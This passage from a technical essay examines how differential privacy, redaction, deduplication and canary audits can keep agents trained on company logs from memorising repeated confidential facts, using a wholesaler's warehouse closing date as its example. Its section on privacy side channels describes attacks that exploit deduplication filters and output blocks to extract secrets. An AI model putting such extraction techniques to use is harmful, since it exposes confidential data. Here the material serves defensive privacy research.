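### The argument that text has no natural unit

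Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that cases like the colleague's illness are normal in human language. They use a demanding standard from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, under which a model preserves privacy only if information stays within the contexts where people expected it to appear. A patient expects his counsellor and perhaps the emergency services to know about his crisis, but not the users of a chatbot.

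Their first premise is that private information has no fixed boundary in text. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob asks who will have custody of the children. Bob never mentions the divorce, but anyone who understands his question can infer it. A later message describing Alice as single also reveals it.

The second premise is that secrets spread across contributors. Bob also tells Charlie about the divorce, so deleting everything Alice wrote, or even every conversation she took part in, leaves the information in Bob's conversation with Charlie. Some people are exposed without contributing any data. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found an employee who had sent his wife's social security number to a co-worker to arrange insurance.

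The third premise is that information does not become less sensitive when more people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publication. A company may give its credit card number to over a hundred employees. In both cases outsiders should not have the information, so there is no number of people, k, above which shared information becomes safe to reveal. But the differential privacy guarantee weakens as k grows.

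Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy cannot meet their standard. They would like a guarantee for each secret, but providing one would require knowing the boundaries of every secret, which differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary. They advise training language models on text that its authors intended for the public. They also see promise in adapting such a model to one person's private data, if only that person uses the adapted model.

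They object to calling the result of differentially private training "privacy-preserving" without saying what it preserves. They do not dispute the mathematics. They accept that differential privacy protects someone as much as withholding her data would, that this is enough for something like a search history, and that training with differential privacy is better for users than the same training without it.

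Agent logs strengthen the second premise. Someone has to decide to pass on a secret in an email, but a search tool copies the Leeds memo into the logs of 150 employees without anyone deciding to share it. Logs also weaken the first premise somewhat, because a tool call usually records which document or customer record it returned. The wholesaler can therefore trace the memo through its log much more easily than anyone could trace Alice's divorce through a collection of messages, at least until the agent paraphrases the memo.

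### What differential privacy is meant to let through

Differential privacy is meant to let an analyst learn whatever could be learned without any one person's data, such as the link between smoking and cancer. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning. Anything released from a dataset that omits a person's secret counts as harmless to her, and so does a nearly identical release from the real data.

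This is the right standard for general patterns. If thousands of employees check stock before they choose a warehouse, the model can learn to do the same without exposing any of them.

The reply works less well when the repeated information is about one person. Removing Alice's messages does not make the dataset harmless to her, because Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Bai and colleagues make the same point with an infectious disease. If a patient has infected her relatives, their records reveal a lot about hers. Since one patient could in principle have infected everybody, they argue, only an empty dataset is free of risk to her, and a release that looked as if it came from an empty dataset would be useless.

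Brown and colleagues are therefore right about Alice's divorce, and the reply is right about checking stock, but differential privacy cannot distinguish the two cases.

For confidential business facts, Brown and colleagues have the better case. The wholesaler cares whether a competitor can obtain the closing date, which is still confidential even though 150 employees know it. The reply that the model would have learned the date without any one employee justifies only the model's behaviour towards each employee, and the secret belongs to the wholesaler.

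Their advice to train only on public text is stricter than this case requires, because by their own standard privacy depends on who uses the model. If every employee is allowed to know when Leeds closes, a model that only employees can use can mention the date without revealing it to anyone who shouldn't know. This would extend their idea of personal adaptation from one person to one company. The same reasoning would not cover a board paper or a disciplinary file, which most employees are not allowed to see.

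Neither the position of Brown and colleagues nor that of their critics helps when the developer wants the model to look a fact up with a tool instead of memorizing it. The price list is public, so reciting it violates nobody's expectations and reveals no one's participation. A model can therefore meet both privacy standards and still give a wrong answer by quoting last month's price.

### Protecting the fact itself

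A privacy definition can also name the secret directly. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, the data owner specifies three things:

- the possible secrets, such as "Leeds closes on 30 June"
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as "30 June" and "31 July"
- the attackers' possible beliefs about how the data came about, including how one record depends on another

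For every such pair s₁ and s₂, every set of beliefs θ and every output ω, the definition requires

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

and the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. The probabilities here cover the uncertainty about the log as well as the noise in training. If the date is 30 June, an attacker expects hundreds of trajectories to mention it, and the definition takes all of them into account at once. As Lin and colleagues observe, this suits a fact whose traces lie scattered over many turns of a conversation.

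The guarantee limits how much the model can change an attacker's beliefs. Suppose an attacker considers all 365 days equally likely and the pairs include every combination of two dates. At ε = 2, the model can raise the probability of 30 June from 0.3% to at most 2%. The choice of pairs also controls which facts are protected. If they include different dates but not "Leeds will close" against "Leeds will stay open", the agent may learn to plan around a closure without learning when it happens. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give a similar business example, in which an attacker must not learn a company's total sales to within 20,000 units.

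They also show that ordinary differential privacy is equivalent to their definition if the presence and content of each person's record are independent of everyone else's. When records depend on one another, some differentially private algorithms let an attacker's odds change by more than a factor of e^ε. The 400 trajectories depend heavily on one another because they all draw on the same decision to close Leeds.

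#### Why assumptions are unavoidable

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that protecting against every possible attacker leaves nothing useful to learn, a result often known as "no free lunch". For any two different logs, D₁ and D₂, one possible attacker is sure that the real log is one of them and considers each equally likely. Some person's record differs between the two, so for this attacker, learning about that record is the same as learning which log is real. The guarantee must therefore make the models trained on D₁ and D₂ nearly indistinguishable. This applies even when D₁ is the full log and D₂ is empty, so the model cannot learn anything useful.

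Such an attacker can hold very strange beliefs, for example that the agent writes formal replies only if Leeds closes on 30 June. If the model learned to write formally, this attacker would conclude that the date was correct, so a guarantee against all attackers would have to prevent the model from learning a tone of voice. The wholesaler has to rule out such beliefs, and the guarantee then depends on how well the wholesaler judges which beliefs are plausible.

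#### What happens on a second release

Another weakness of Pufferfish is that two releases can each be private but together fully reveal the fact they were meant to protect, which matters for a company that retrains its model every month. In a simple example from Bai and colleagues, a program holds a real log in which Leeds closes either on 30 June or on another date. It generates a false log of the opposite kind and publishes both, always with the 30 June log first. An attacker who sees one publication learns nothing about which log is real, so ε is 0. If the program runs again, it generates a new false log but publishes the same real one, so the attacker can identify the real log because it appears twice.

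The definition allows a company to publish its log like this, though no sensible company would. Bai and colleagues prove that the ε values of a Pufferfish method add up over repeated releases, as they do in differential privacy, only if the method satisfies additional conditions of the same type as those of differential privacy. They recommend starting with a differentially private algorithm and converting its ε according to how strongly one entry influences the others.

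They demonstrated this on Markov chains, in which each value depends directly only on the one before it. A log in which one decision affects 400 trajectories is much harder to handle. The conversion would probably end up close to group privacy, with a tiny ε for each trajectory, because the closing date strongly influences all of them. Pufferfish matches the wholesaler's goal more closely than user-level privacy does, but it does not make that goal easier to reach.

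### Choosing a unit from the harm

When choosing which unit to protect, a company should therefore start with the harm it fears rather than the unit its software supports.

1. **Describe the harm in a sentence.** "A competitor who uses our public chatbot learns that Leeds closes on 30 June" is specific enough. "The model leaks data" is not.
2. **Check that disclosure is the problem.** If the fear is that the agent will quote old prices, no privacy unit will help, and the company should test whether the agent still looks prices up.
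3. **Compare the model's users with the people who may know the fact.** If everyone who can prompt the model may read the memo, restricting access to the model may be enough.
4. **Work out where the fact can occur.** Count the trajectories, users, teams and documents that contain it, in any wording, and include the final answers.
5. **Take the smallest unit that contains every occurrence.** For a customer's address, this is the customer. For something that an employee told only the agent, it is the employee.
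6. **Count the units.** With only a few hundred or fewer, private training will probably learn little. The company should then remove the fact from the log, or leave out the runs that contain it, and choose a smaller unit for the remaining data.
7. **Train and report with the same unit.** The program has to sample and clip by that unit, or limit how many examples each unit can affect, and the company should state the unit whenever it states ε.

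If the company chooses the unit in the fourth step by looking at the log, the choice depends on private data, and the calculation of ε does not account for it. To avoid this, the company can rely on what it already knows about its business, such as which tools return customer records, or compute the counts with differential privacy and include their privacy loss in ε.

At the wholesaler, the procedure gives different answers for different parts of the log. Employees and customers both need protection as people, so each trajectory should list the employee who made the request and every customer whose record a tool returned. The wholesaler should remove the team's password and the colleague's illness from the log before training. The price list needs no privacy unit. The smallest unit that contains every occurrence of the Leeds date is the search tool, and protecting that unit would leave the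 model almost nothing to learn. If outsiders will use the model, the wholesaler has to delete the date from the log or limit how often it occurs.

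## Limiting and testing the repetition of facts alongside private training

Differentially private training usefully limits what a model learns about a fact only if few trajectories contain that fact. A company can therefore improve the protection by reducing repetition before training. The wholesaler would find the 400 trajectories that contain the Leeds closing date and remove the date from all of them, or from all but a handful.

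In ordinary training on web text, removing repeated passages greatly reduces memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies from 2022. In one, models trained on the original text produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on text with exact copies and near-copies removed. The other found that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorise text with few copies.

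However, deduplication tools look for similar wording, and the memo, the site list and the calendar entry state the same fact in mostly different words, so the wholesaler has to search for the fact itself.

### From 400 trajectories to four

A program first has to turn the text into facts it can compare. Database results already have named fields. For memos and answers, a language model can break the text into short claims, as in the FactScore test, and write each claim as a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Leeds warehouse, closing date, 30 June".

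The program then links claims that state the same fact. "Leeds shuts at the end of June" and "last day at Leeds: 30/6" should lead to the same entry. Matching subjects and attributes will find many of these pairs, and a language model can classify the doubtful ones.

Next, the company chooses a cap, k, and the program keeps each fact in at most k trajectories. The cap should be zero for known secrets and can be higher for the many facts that nobody has labelled as secret. It should apply to statements about particular customers, sites and documents, but not to habits such as checking stock, which the model is supposed to learn from repetition. If the privacy unit is a user, the cap should count users instead of trajectories.

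In every other trajectory, the program removes or replaces the fact wherever it occurs, including in search queries and the final answer. Models memorise a secret much faster when the input hides it, so deleting the date from the memo but not from the answer can do more harm than leaving both alone. A consistent replacement keeps the trajectory useful:

| Part | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Model message with tool call | Search for the nearest warehouse, Leeds | Search for the nearest warehouse, Redmoor |
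| Tool output | The Leeds warehouse closes on 30 June | The Redmoor warehouse closes on 27 June |
| Final answer | Ship from Doncaster, because Leeds will have closed | Ship from Doncaster, because Redmoor will have closed |

The invented name and date stay the same within a trajectory but differ between trajectories. The agent can still learn to read a memo and avoid a closed warehouse, but memorising a particular date does not help it. The company then trains on the edited log with DP-SGD.

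Suppose the wholesaler wants ε = 4 for the closing date and keeps the date in k = 4 trajectories. The simple group-privacy bound multiplies the ε of one trajectory by k, so each trajectory can have an ε of at most 4/4 = 1. Its δ must also be about 31 times smaller than the δ for the fact. With a sampling rate of 1% and 673 steps, σ would have to rise from about 1, which gives ε = 2 per trajectory, to roughly 1.6.

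An ε of 4 is still a loose limit, since it allows an outcome to become 55 times as likely. If training without the four trajectories had a 1 in 365 chance of producing a model that names 30 June, training with them could raise that chance to about 15% under the bound. A single trajectory at ε = 1 could raise it only to 0.7%. Without a cap, the 400 trajectories would have a combined ε of 400.

The calculation compares the edited log with one that lacks the four trajectories. The wholesaler may prefer to compare it with a log that keeps the trajectories and changes only the date. Each changed trajectory then counts as one removed and one added, so the ε for each trajectory would have to be 0.5.

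### Copies the program does not find

The cap depends on finding nearly every copy. If the program finds 95% of the 400 occurrences, it misses 20, and the date remains in 24 trajectories instead of four. At ε = 1 per trajectory, the bound for the fact is ε = 24, which is no protection. Even a program that finds 99% would leave it in eight. The misses will also tend to share a cause, because a program that fails to connect "the end of the month" with 30 June will fail every time someone uses the phrase.

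Other facts can reveal the closing date. The log may show that the last delivery to Leeds is on 29 June, that its staff start in Doncaster on 1 July and that the lease runs for six months from January. If the program treats ten such clues as separate facts and keeps each in four trajectories, 40 trajectories still point to the closing date. The program would have to apply one cap to all the clues, and it may not detect that they point to the same date.

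*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that near-copies are common in The Pile, a large collection of text. Of the sequences that occurred 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 near-copies. The true number is probably higher, because the search only counted near-copies that had exact duplicates themselves. A tool that reduces 32 exact copies to one can therefore leave dozens of altered copies, which also contribute to memorisation.

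### How a filter can break the privacy guarantee

The trajectory-level guarantee assumes that removing one trajectory from the log removes one trajectory from the training data. A filter that compares trajectories can violate this assumption.

Suppose the program deletes a fact everywhere once more than four trajectories contain it. Four trajectories mention the Leeds date, and then a fifth employee asks about Leeds. The program now deletes the date from the other four trajectories, which would have kept it without hers, so the training sets with and without her trajectory differ in five trajectories. If each of the four edits counts as a removal and an addition, the sets are nine steps apart, and a reported ε of 1 becomes 9.

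*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this effect. To test whether a picture is in the training data, the attacker adds an altered copy with a wrong label. If the picture is there, deduplication removes the copy, and the model never learns the wrong label. The attacker then queries the model with the copy to see whether it learned that label. When the filter deleted all duplicates, the attack detected 98% of the targets that were in the data and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that were not. Without deduplication, the best attack in the comparison detected 6.3%.

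Differentially private training did not prevent the attack. The researchers made 256 altered pictures that were each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but were too different from one another to count as duplicates. The filter removed nearly all of these pictures when the target was in the data and kept them all when it was not. The researchers trained 128 models with DP-SGD and estimated the true ε from the attacker's success.

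| ε according to the DP-SGD calculation | ε of the whole system, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

The calculation for DP-SGD was correct, but it applied to the data after deduplication and not to the data that people had contributed.

Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for text. An attacker who knows all of a form except one word, such as a diagnosis, can plant strings to test a guess at that word. The filter cuts the strings down to a recognisable remainder only if the guess is correct. The attacker needs a way to get text into the training data, and agent logs offer many because tools return text that outsiders wrote. For example, a customer of the wholesaler could put the strings in the delivery notes on an order.

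Blocking the fact after training creates another leak. If the wholesaler stops the model from printing "Leeds closes on 30 June", an outsider can ask it to repeat the sentence with each date of the year and see which version is blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a filter that held 1,000 secret keys. They recovered about 90% of the keys through language models that had never trained on them, using around 340,000 queries for each key.

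They still recommend deduplication, because repeated data is more dangerous in practice than these attacks. The wholesaler should follow that advice, but it can then no longer quote the ε of the training step as the ε of the whole process.

### Conditions for safe filtering

A filter preserves the privacy guarantee if it processes each protected unit independently of the others. The table shows how filtering affects a reported ε of 1 per trajectory, assuming a trajectory contains at most five capped facts.

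| Filter | What else can change when one trajectory is removed | ε per trajectory for the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pattern that finds telephone numbers | Nothing | 1 |
| A list of confidential documents, drawn up without using the log | Nothing | 1 |
| A cap that keeps each fact in its first four trajectories | One other trajectory per fact | Up to 11 |
| A rule that deletes a fact everywhere once five trajectories contain it | Four other trajectories per fact | Up to 41 |

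Removing repeats among one employee's own trajectories is safe under user-level privacy, because the changes stay within one privacy unit, but not under trajectory-level privacy, where each trajectory is a separate unit.

The cap of four weakens a guarantee for the closing date less than it weakens one for each trajectory. If the program handles every fact separately and edits trajectories instead of deleting them, changing the date throughout the log affects only the four edited trajectories that still contain it. The wholesaler could then have a valid guarantee for the fact and a much weaker one for each trajectory. The linking step can also undermine the guarantee for the fact, for example if one ambiguous sentence makes the program merge two facts.

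A company that needs to compare trajectories can include the filter in its privacy calculation. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) shows how to calculate how much deduplication and other common preparation steps add to the overall privacy loss.

Another solution is to find the repeated facts privately. The program counts how many trajectories contain each fact, adds noise to the counts and lists every fact whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. It then deletes the listed facts from each trajectory separately. The total ε is the sum of the ε for counting and the ε for training.

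If each trajectory contributes at most five facts and counting has ε = 1, the Laplace noise has scale 5. A threshold of about 75 keeps the δ for counting at one in a million, because a fact from a single trajectory will almost never enter the list. The Leeds date, with 400 occurrences, would almost always pass this threshold, but a fact with 30 would almost never pass. Private counting can therefore remove the most frequent facts without breaking the guarantee, but it cannot enforce a cap of four.

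### Redaction combined with private training

Research on combining the two began with the simpler aim of limiting noise to sensitive words. In 2021, Weiyan Shi and colleagues proposed *selective differential privacy*, which is defined by comparing two datasets that differ only in a sensitive message. Its training method uses a detector to find sensitive tokens, then adds noise only to the parts of the computation that involve them.

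Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) point out in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that this approach gives no protection to sensitive tokens the detector misses. If the detector were perfect, the noise would be unnecessary, because the developer could delete the sensitive tokens and train without it, for an ε of 0.

*Confidentially redacted training* is designed to allow for mistakes by the detector that looks for secrets. It masks every repeat of a sentence after the first occurrence, then masks whatever the detector finds. A second, more cautious detector separates the sentences that may still contain a secret from those that almost certainly do not. Training alternates between DP-SGD on the first group and ordinary gradient descent on the second.

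The guarantee compares training on a secret with training on a mask in its place, so it protects the secret's content but not its existence. If the first detector finds the secret, ε is 0. If only the cautious detector flags it, ε is that of DP-SGD. If the first detector misses several copies of a secret or several related secrets, their ε values add up.

Zhao, Li and Wang also give an average guarantee for a secret drawn at random from some population. If the first detector misses a fraction γ of such secrets, ε falls to

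log(1 + γ · (e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and γ = 10%, this gives about 0.16. They report 0.12, probably because they hold δ fixed. The average doesn't help much with the Leeds date, because a detector built for names and telephone numbers will miss a closing date in all 400 trajectories rather than in a random 10% of them.

They tested the method on two sets of about 10,000 customer-service dialogues, one written by people and one simulated. They planted ten invented ID numbers, each 20 times, and varied the share of secrets that the detector missed from 0% to 50%. Exposure stayed close to 0 at every miss rate, and GPT-2's perplexity was little worse than with ordinary training. Under selective differential privacy, or redaction followed by ordinary training, exposure rose sharply once the detector missed any secrets.

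However, the 20 planted sentences were identical. The program removes duplicates by comparing a hash of each sentence (a short code computed from its text), so it would reduce them to one before private training began. If 20 people had stated the number in different words, all 20 sentences could have remained.

Later methods are designed to lose less accuracy. *PrivCode* (2025) describes Just Fine-tune Twice, in which the model first trains without noise on redacted data to learn the subject and style, then trains with DP-SGD on the original data. For the wholesaler, the second stage would bring back all 400 occurrences of the date, so the method also needs a cap. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) concentrates the noise on the gradients of sensitive tokens, and can also suppress memorised tokens in a model already trained without privacy. This method also requires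 knowing which tokens are sensitive.

*Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) encrypts or hashes the sensitive parts of medical text and leaves the rest readable. Encrypting everything greatly reduced accuracy, but encrypting only the sensitive parts recovered much of it. The paper presents this method as a complement to private fine-tuning. Repetition could still be a problem if the same key always turned "Leeds" into the same code. The model could learn the closing date of the warehouse with that code, and anyone who worked out that the code meant "Leeds" would then know when the Leeds warehouse closes.

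*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for repeated facts. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each with an invented medicine. They split the extra records into five groups of 20 and included the records in each group 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times. They then fine-tuned two models, with 4 billion and 20 billion weights, and measured the probability each model assigned to the invented medicine after the start of the record or after a question about the patient.

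Removing names, addresses and other identifiers helped very little with the repeated records, because details such as the name of a medicine or the closing date of a warehouse are not identifiers. DP-SGD with ε = 8 per record resisted leakage even at 64 copies, but it made the models substantially worse at predicting new records. In a third approach, GPT-5.5 rewrote each record and replaced rare details with plausible inventions. This also resisted leakage at 64 copies and reduced the models' predictive ability less than DP-SGD did, but it carries no formal guarantee.

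The result for DP-SGD is much stronger than the formal guarantee, which gives 64 copies at ε = 8 a combined ε of 512. It does not settle the wholesaler's case, because the private training was short. If it made two passes through the data, like the other runs, it took about 29 steps. Assuming σ was near 0.6, the idealised ratio of push to noise for 64 copies was roughly 40, compared with about 104 over 673 steps and 126 over 1,000 steps for the Leeds date at σ = 1.

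Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a defence that needs no list of sensitive tokens. They split the data into random halves and train a reference model on one. They train a second model on the other half and penalise every token to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. On student essays and medical cases, this reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. Differential privacy reached that level only by losing most of the gain from fine-tuning.

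This defence would probably not work for the closing date. Each half of the log would contain about 200 of the 400 trajectories, so both models would learn the date and the penalty would not apply. The wholesaler could put all 400 in the same half, but it would first have to find and link them.

### Private synthetic trajectories

A company can also train a generator on its logs with DP-SGD, use it to produce artificial trajectories and fine-tune the agent on those. SYNAPSE used this approach for requests. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the artificial trajectories have the same ε, δ and privacy unit as the generator, however many the company produces.

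The gap for repeated facts is also the same. If the generator learns the Leeds date from 400 real trajectories, it may write the date into hundreds of artificial ones. The company would probably fine-tune the agent on these without noise, since the privacy guarantee already holds. The agent could then learn the date more firmly than the generator did.

Synthetic trajectories make filtering easier. The company can count facts, remove near-copies and cap how often each fact appears across the whole synthetic log without weakening the privacy guarantee, but only if the filter uses nothing from the real log, such as a list of secrets found there.

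### An audit for repeated facts

None of these methods shows whether a finished agent has learned a repeated fact. The wholesaler can test this with invented facts, such as the closing date of a warehouse that does not exist. If it draws each date at random from the 365 days of the year, an agent that has not learned the date has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

The auditor plants each fact in m trajectories belonging to u users. The wording should vary as it does in the real log, with memos, site lists, calendar entries and answers that only imply the date. A second set with identical wording would show how much the variation matters. The auditor should also include some trajectories where the answer states the date but the tool output lacks it, because redaction errors produce this pattern.

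Choosing m, the number of trajectories that contain a planted fact, separately from u, the number of employees they come from, tests the privacy unit. User-level privacy treats 20 trajectories from one employee as a single unit, so its guarantee covers the fact. The guarantee is far weaker if the 20 trajectories come from 20 employees. A group of facts with m = 400 and u = 150 would imitate the Leeds date. Planting 20 different facts at that frequency takes 8,000 trajectories, or 8% of the log, so the planted trajectories should replace ordinary ones of a similar kind.

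Each canary frequency needs its own training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that frequent canaries can raise the exposure of rarer ones, so an audit that mixes frequencies could overstate the risk for rare facts.

The auditor trains one model privately and another without privacy on the same log, then trains a third privately on a log without the planted facts, to serve as the reference. The reference model should not be trained on a random half of the log, as it is in the method of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, because it would learn the repeated facts too. The non-private model must stay inside the company.

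All the models then answer questions under three conditions, with the secret visible, hidden or replaced, as Schwarzschild and colleagues advise.

| Condition | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Tools off and no source text | Whether the model can recall the date from its weights |
| A memo with the planted date | Whether the model can read and use the memo |
| A memo with a different date | Whether the model follows the memo or an older date in its weights |

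The auditor should phrase each question in several ways and record both the written answers and the rank of the correct date among all 365. With 365 dates, the highest possible exposure is about 8.5. The auditor should also report the learning-rate schedule and the positions of the planted trajectories, since both can change exposure even when m stays the same.

The private model can recall a fact planted in 400 trajectories without violating its guarantee, but such recall shows that the company needs a lower cap or has to delete such facts. If the model recalls facts planted in only one trajectory more often than ε and δ allow, there is probably an error in the sampling, clipping or noise.

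If the private model fails to recall the planted facts, this is evidence that the privacy method worked only if the non-private model does recall them. If neither model does, the planted trajectories may have been too weak a test. Testing more facts also gives a more precise result. If the private model recalls none of 20, its true recall rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming that the facts are independent. If it recalls none of 100, the upper limit is about 3%.

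Even a large audit covers only the questions, frequencies and training settings it used. Other prompts or later reinforcement learning might still bring out a fact that the audit missed. Unlike an invented date, the real closing date is also connected to other facts, such as delivery schedules and staff moves, which may help the model learn it. The wholesaler should therefore repeat the closed-tool questions with a few real facts from its log, and rerun the audit after each round of training.
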